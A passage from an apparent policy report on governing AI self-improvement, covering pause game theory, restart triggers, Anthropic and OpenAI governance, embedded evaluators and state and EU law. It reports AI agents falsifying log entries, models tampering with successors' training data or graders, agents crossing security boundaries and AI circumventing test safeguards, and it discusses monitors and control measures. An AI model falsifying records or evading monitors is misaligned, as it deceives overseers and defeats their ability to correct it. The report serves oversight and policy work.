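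Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), it thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to agree. The labs would also need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American.

Within weeks of the letter, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its work. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra in early September. This is good evidence that a leading company can survive a partial two-week pause, but little evidence either way about a six-month one.

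In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a simple game to examine the logic of stopping alone. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but a single process causes expected damage *r* to both players. In one version of the game, a second process doubles the damage. In the other, it adds none, because self-improvement is either disastrous whoever starts it or safe for everyone.

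| One player's choice | Payoff if the other goes ahead | Payoff if the other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, when the risks add up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Go ahead, when the second process adds no risk | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |

When the risks add up and *r* is below ½, both players go ahead and both benefit. If *r* is between ½ and 1, each still does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. At *r* = ¾, for example, each ends up with −½ instead of the 0 they would get if neither went ahead. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that people usually have in mind. If *r* is above 1, going ahead hurts a player more than it helps, so each should hold back even if the other doesn't.

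When a second process adds no risk, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of *r*. If *r* is above 1, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. It is stable for both to hold back. It is also stable for both to go ahead, because a player who stops alone suffers the same damage and loses the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is lighting candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without.

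The payoffs also imply that the more danger a company sees, the less proof it needs that its rivals will stop too. At *r* = 1.5, going ahead yields −0.5 whatever the other player does, while holding back yields 0 if the other also holds back and −1.5 if it goes ahead. Holding back is therefore better only if the chance that the other goes ahead is below one third. At *r* = 10, holding back is better as long as that chance is below 90%.

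Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the risk, not the logic of competition. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, which favours continuing carefully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Häggström believes a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, without waiting for competitors.

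Another key question is whether a second lab adds risk. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, holding back is the better choice once *r* exceeds 2, whatever the other player does. It seems unlikely that a second lab adds no risk, because two labs can fail in different ways and the second gives thieves another set of weights to steal.

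The game leaves out that real companies move more than once, can watch each other and can change what others believe. Some supporters of stopping rely on these differences and call their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander opposes SURA, but his first choice, as quoted by Pace in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants the more careful companies to be able to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this fallback amounts to the same plan as an open race, because every racer thinks it is the good one.

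The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a more practical proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One frontier lab would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, on terms that suit its own organisation. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and it would resume if other labs did not follow. This limits what the first company can lose and gives the others a definition of a pause that they can copy. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals might do.

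Lifland would go further. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Development would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland argues that domestic restraint can't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

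These arguments show that a company should separate two kinds of trigger for stopping, though they don't settle whether it should stop for a year while its rivals continue. A sabotaged successor, stolen weights or a failed monitor makes continuing dangerous for the company itself, so it should stop regardless of what its rivals do. The second kind is a general concern that progress is too fast, where part of the benefit of slowing depends on what others do. Anthropic's February change attached a condition about competitors to the whole promise, but that condition fits only the second kind.

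### Evidence for a restart

Experts have not agreed on what would make full self-improvement safe to start. Conitzer took part in a working group on this question in October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One person declined to participate because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others filled a spreadsheet with proposed conditions, which ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI and ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

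Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people could no longer follow at all. Better cybersecurity might be enough to prepare for the first outcome, but hardly for the last.

A company can set narrower conditions for restarting work after a specific failure. The table gives examples.

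| Trigger | What halts | Evidence for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a model tampered with a successor's data, graders or tests | All work on that successor, and the suspect model's access to research | The cause, a new version trained from a point before the tampering, and a written outside opinion |
| An agent crosses a security boundary | Every workload of the same type | A repaired system that both outside testers and AI agents have failed to break out of |
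| Monitoring or logging fails for more than a day | Autonomous research by agents | Restored records, and planted cases caught at least as often as before |
| Unreviewed changes reach training or grading code | Further changes to that code | A completed review of the backlog, with a count of the faults |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Training of more capable models on the same systems | The route of the theft, and an outside test that confirms it is closed |

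The person on call can start any of these halts, but only the named senior officer can end one, and only with the safety reviewer's agreement. A recommendation from the delayed project's team is not enough on its own. If nobody has produced the evidence by the review date, the halt continues. An exception for urgent work would need its own written reason and an end date, or exceptions would gradually become the norm.

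The evidence for restarting must address the cause of the halt. After a break-out, patching the server is not enough if training also rewarded the model for looking for ways around its limits. The amount of evidence required should also determine the length of the pause, so managers should calculate how long the tests will take before promising a restart date. If a repaired model has to pass the same 30,000 clean trials as a new one, the company must run more than 2,100 a day to finish in two weeks. If it can run only 500 a day, the pause will last at least 60 days.

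Companies should practice restarting as well as stopping. Two drills a year, each ending with a real restart decision, would show whether a stopped run can resume undamaged and whether the approvers ask for the evidence the plan requires.

### The state a plan should aim at

A plan that includes a pause has to state what the time is for. Many people in the industry hope to use it to automate alignment research, so that AI can work out how to keep stronger AI safe. Conitzer supports some AI help with this research but objects to handing all of it over. Once people stop contributing, the system they leave in charge is their last piece of alignment work, so they have to get it right. Conitzer has the impression that even the keenest supporters of this approach don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement.

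For now, a plan should aim to let AI do much of the research while keeping people able to understand and reverse the important decisions, and to build successors no faster than they can be checked. A loop without people would stay off, indefinitely if necessary, until the company has published conditions for running it, outsiders have accepted those conditions, and independent testers have confirmed that the company meets them.

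Leaders of AI companies have already taken similar positions. Amodei writes that it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding. Altman and Brockman say human control matters more than building superintelligence. But Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as making the closed loop its core plan, and a waiting period alone would only delay it. A company that means to keep people in the loop permanently, or until it meets stated conditions, should say so in its prospectus.

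A company also needs to be able to stay paused until it has met the conditions for restarting. If its budget assumes a more capable model every few months, it will treat each pause as an emergency. It can plan for at least one long pause by keeping enough revenue from existing models, giving research staff other work, and agreeing with customers in advance that release dates may slip.

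## Who answers for the decisions, and how outsiders can check

A pause lasts only as long as the people who can end it choose to wait. The other rules in a plan depend on people in the same way, so the plan has to state who answers for applying them. That takes five things:

- a named person who makes the decision, so that nobody can later blame a committee
- a reason that this person writes down before anyone knows how the decision will turn out
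- somebody who can overrule the decision, and whose job does not depend on the person who made it
- a record that outsiders can test against evidence the company did not pick for them
- a consequence for breaking the rules, which the company sets in advance.

### How Anthropic decides

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and which development and deployment plans may go ahead. Before they decide, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. Afterwards, the two executives send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and whose members have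 no financial stake in Anthropic.

Directors can therefore see which objections the executives rejected, but only after the decision. A board can always order its executives to reverse course, but this procedure doesn't require it to vote, so an uneasy director has to challenge the executives instead of withholding approval.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This argument says that a company's models add little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same danger. If Anthropic relies on it while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

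The executives can avoid this vote quite easily. One of the two, the responsible scaling officer, settles questions of interpretation and so can judge whether the argument played a "major" role. And if they rate the absolute risk as low, they don't need an argument about competitors at all. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a similar problem that Anthropic saw in its older policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. They suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. That rule would be harder to avoid, because the vote would be required however the executives argued their case.

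A plan also has to specify how disputes between executives and safety staff are settled. If the senior officer overrules the safety reviewer's veto, the work could stay on hold until a named director has heard both sides and confirmed the decision to overrule in writing. Shareholders put pressure on the directors of a listed company, so this director should be appointed by a body without shares, such as the Trust.

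### Deadlines and staff reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A separate 30-day deadline for a markedly riskier internal model starts only when the company determines that the model is riskier. Nothing limits how long that determination may take, and if the company never makes it, no report has to cover the model. A plan can avoid this by counting the deadline from the first day of internal use.

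Employees may notice a problem long before any report is published. At Anthropic they can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include at least one executive who does not report to the responsible scaling officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

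In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. That should help an engineer who isn't sure whether a skipped test breaks the rules and doesn't want to accuse anyone. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no special rule for reports about the chief executive. A plan should send those straight to a director, because the chief executive ranks above the other executives.

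Staff also act as a check on what Anthropic leaves out of the public version of its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees see each report in full, and others see a lightly redacted version. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could read the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was both important to the assessment and highly sensitive. With 200 readers, a misleading public version would still probably draw an objection.

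About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so reviewers could confirm that the right people signed a report on time even if its conclusion was wrong. In the policy, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a confirmed breach but names no specific penalty. A plan could specify at least one, such as an automatic halt to the work in question and a public notice within a week.

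### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to the Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the European Union, where the Irish company's board also oversees the risks.

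Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Anthropic could usefully copy this practice. For example, if the argument depends partly on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, the document could state that the argument fails once models stop writing their reasoning down, so that outsiders know what to look for.

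Other parts of OpenAI's framework are looser. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the risk is that they might get around oversight. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The framework mentions employee reports as one way to detect an incident but doesn't specify who receives them. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board, and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

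### Outside reviews of Risk Reports

METR has done most of the outside reviewing so far. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and examined the risk of AI agents inside them starting to operate without authorisation.

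Anthropic's policy now has detailed rules for such reviews. The company selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests that can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at the company.

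Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions that the law requires. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

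The policy requires a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow and conclude that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" until they are met. In April the Trust gained the power to demand a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes in a post on the August Risk Report that it had not yet done so. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this work, and it treats the work as an experiment. It has gone further than the policy requires by inviting METR to review several reports.

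Those reviews have had some effect. METR criticised the February report's section on automated research, then published an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR kept the original review online and described the differences, so readers can see what the company changed in response to criticism.

But the reviews come late. METR published its review of the August report on November 5, 83 days after the report appeared and 113 days after the report's cut-off date. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust review a report, and that it may later require this. Until reviews are finished that early, a reviewer can correct the company's account of a decision but has little chance to influence the decision itself.

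A review of a written report can also miss a safeguard that isn't running. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million and considered the gap more serious than the raised risk rating, which got most of the news coverage. The disclosure counts in favour of self-reporting, because a company that only wanted to look good would have left it out. But it also shows that a safeguard can be off for months even at a company that publishes unusually detailed accounts of its safeguards.

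### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone has to watch the company at work to catch such failures. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

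Anthropic acted first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on September 18 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

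Sam Altman had promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman had promised "employee level" access and describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The pilot includes a four-month project, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and a six-week one, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

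| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six people | Whether models covertly undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitors under discussion |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
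| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different pledge, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The company gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

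Unlike an employee, who can follow a suspicion wherever it leads, an assessor with a fixed scope has to ask the company before looking further, and the company can refuse. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. A plan should require the company to record every refused request, with a reason, and give the list to the board and the evaluators to publish.

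### What evaluators may publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, redact the evidence for them. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms which important evidence it had to leave out. But because most of the key evidence is secret, readers largely have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

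Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a report meant to slow a race should not help rivals speed up. METR's spring pilot with four companies had hardly any important redactions beyond those METR flagged in the text. Secrecy may therefore become more of a problem as evaluators get closer to the methods that drive self-improvement. A second evaluator could help by reading the same secret evidence and publishing whether it reaches the same conclusion.

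OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of interviews. According to a thread by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

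The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken guess published as fact. But conversations are often the only way to learn that somebody ignored a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is very useful here, because a company that refuses repeatedly will look as if it is hiding something.

### Independence and the power to stop work

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices. The duties Amodei lists for evaluators do not include stopping a training run. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

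SE Gyges has a point about staffing. If six evaluators each read 50 transcripts a day, they would get through 1,500 in a working week, or 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags. They can still learn a great deal from a well-chosen sample, provided they choose it themselves. Money may not be the main constraint, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and qualified people are harder to find.

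Independence is harder to judge. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's narrower conflict rules for reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates but not friends. Still, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, and that is better evidence of its candour than any rule about friendships would be.

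Commercial ties may matter more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see, or how they should report. One solution would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for a body outside their control to assign the evaluators.

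Developers also have a fair concern that an evaluator who can see everything is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though the key only gave access to public models. OpenAI has its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, which reduces this risk without limiting what they may study.

Anthropic's general reply to its critics is that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, because Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. The written outside opinion required at the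 last evaluation gate would let evaluators' findings influence the decision without giving evaluators authority over anyone's staff.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

The company can change any of these arrangements, which weakens them all. At Anthropic, the two executives bound by the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

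Some of the changes tightened the rules. The April version strengthened the Trust, and the July version required the company to disclose when it makes redactions. Williams and Freund viewed February's rewrite more favourably after studying it more closely, partly because it introduced Risk Reports, but they acknowledge that the rewrite led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments.

A plan has to change as its writers learn. Changes that make it stricter should take effect immediately, but changes that weaken it should wait 60 days, during which the old rule still applies and the evaluators publish an opinion. A company could still abandon a promise, but it would have to announce the change at least 60 days before the promise came due.

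### What a company tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the American public can't rewrite the rules on what it tells investors. People who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove intent. Directors and the officers who signed the statement can be liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Nobody at Anthropic faces a comparable risk simply for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy.

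This may explain why Anthropic's filings in November were so frank. American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possible risk when it has already happened. Anthropic's first amendment is consistent with this explanation, since it replaced a warning about noticing an acceleration too late with a statement that this had happened.

Securities law protects investors, though, so it covers safety only where a problem could affect the value of the shares. A near miss that caused no financial loss may never appear in a filing. Companies must report certain events within four business days, including serious cybersecurity incidents, but safety findings about a model are not on the list. Lawyers tend to write warnings broadly enough to cover almost anything, which makes it hard to tell a real alarm from a precaution.

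The legal pressure also eased once Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors who sue over a company's later statements generally have to prove that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. Forecasts in later filings have some legal protection if they come with meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic relied partly on forecasts when it determined that it had met its research threshold, so a similar statement today would carry less legal risk. A plan can partly make up for the weaker legal pressure by requiring the responsible scaling officer to approve every statement about AI safety in a filing, and the company to post the same statement on its safety pages that day.

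## What laws and governments require

Securities law covers AI safety only where investors could lose money. California, New York and the European Union have laws that address catastrophic risks from AI directly, though none was written mainly with self-improvement in mind. The table compares how they apply to a model that a company uses in its own research.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
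|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Computing power that brings a model under the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Covers a model that is never released | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Names loss of control | Yes, as a model "evading" control | Yes, in the same words | Yes |
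| Names self-improvement | No | No | Yes, in the voluntary Code |
| Who receives the information | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

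California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. Two of the ten concern AI research directly. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic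 risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 covers a model that never leaves the company, but the public learns little about it. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. For internal use, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law gives the office no power to reject an assessment or to order a company to stop using a model.

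"Catastrophic risk" covers only incidents that the company can foresee and that would each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways: it gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Research that moves too fast for anyone to check does not meet this definition on its own.

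Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, so SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of its model weights if nobody is hurt. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if it causes no harm, provided it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

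That definition covers a model that sabotages its successor, but it leaves the developer much to interpret. In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified log entries during a test of hacking, not of deception. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the company decides first. A plan can avoid this argument by committing the developer to report every confirmed case of tampering to the state, whether or not the law requires it.

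SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous channel for reports, update them monthly, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the reports accuse. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a skipped test while working on training data may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

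Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law matters more because a company violates it by breaking its own published framework, which makes some of the company's promises enforceable. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise little. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

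A company can also put its stricter commitments in a document other than the framework it designates under the law. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53. Its commitment to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, so California would probably find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking that commitment. The governance framework also covers internal use more narrowly than SB 53 requires, since the law mentions circumvention of oversight only as one example of the internal risks that a framework must address.

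The threshold of 10^26 operations is another weakness, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computing power. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A research model below the threshold is not covered by the law, no matter how much of its successor it builds. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

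### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced most of the original with California's wording, including the duties on internal use.

The remaining differences mostly favour the regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the summaries on internal use as matching California's, but New York's regulator must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly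 one.

The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. It can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. That power could become the most useful part of the law for overseeing self-improvement, because the office might be able to request regular figures on the share of research done by AI without waiting for a new statute.

A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's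 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Federal action could weaken both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. A plan should therefore adopt the state requirements as its own commitments, so that they still apply if the laws no longer do.

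### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Commission, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, these include loss of control over a model. The Act's preamble also mentions the risk of models "training other models", which comes close to describing the self-improvement loop.

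The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers four main risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The chapter lists self-improvement, and models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems, as possible sources of loss of control. But the Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A developer may use other means to show that it complies with the Act.

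It is doubtful whether any of this applies to a model that a company never sells. The Act's duties attach to models placed on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to the preamble, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model fits this description. The counterargument is that a model is essential to a commercial product if it writes the code and grades the training for the company's next commercial model. This argument gets stronger as AI does more of the work, but a plan can't count on a court accepting it.

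A developer that later sells the model also has to assess risks that arose during development, but by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

The EU has much stronger enforcement powers than either state. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, but the company could still use a withdrawn model in research.

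### Government commitments without legal force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
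2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord applies to unreleased models because its first layer covers training. Its outside assessment goes further than either state law. But the four layers don't mention self-improvement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. It may have some indirect legal force in California, where falsely claiming to have the four layers could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

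The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks disagreed about how much remained to be done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by heads of state and government, appeared eight days before the accord. It warns that capable AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission support the statement and want mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). *World leaders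 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they also want countries to share incident reports and may seek a UN-backed institution. Mandatory testing would be a real change for American developers, but the statement does not oblige any government to pass a law.

Britain has proposed a further agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for its G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office describes a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented it on November 30, giving as one reason that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The compact has no agreed terms yet.

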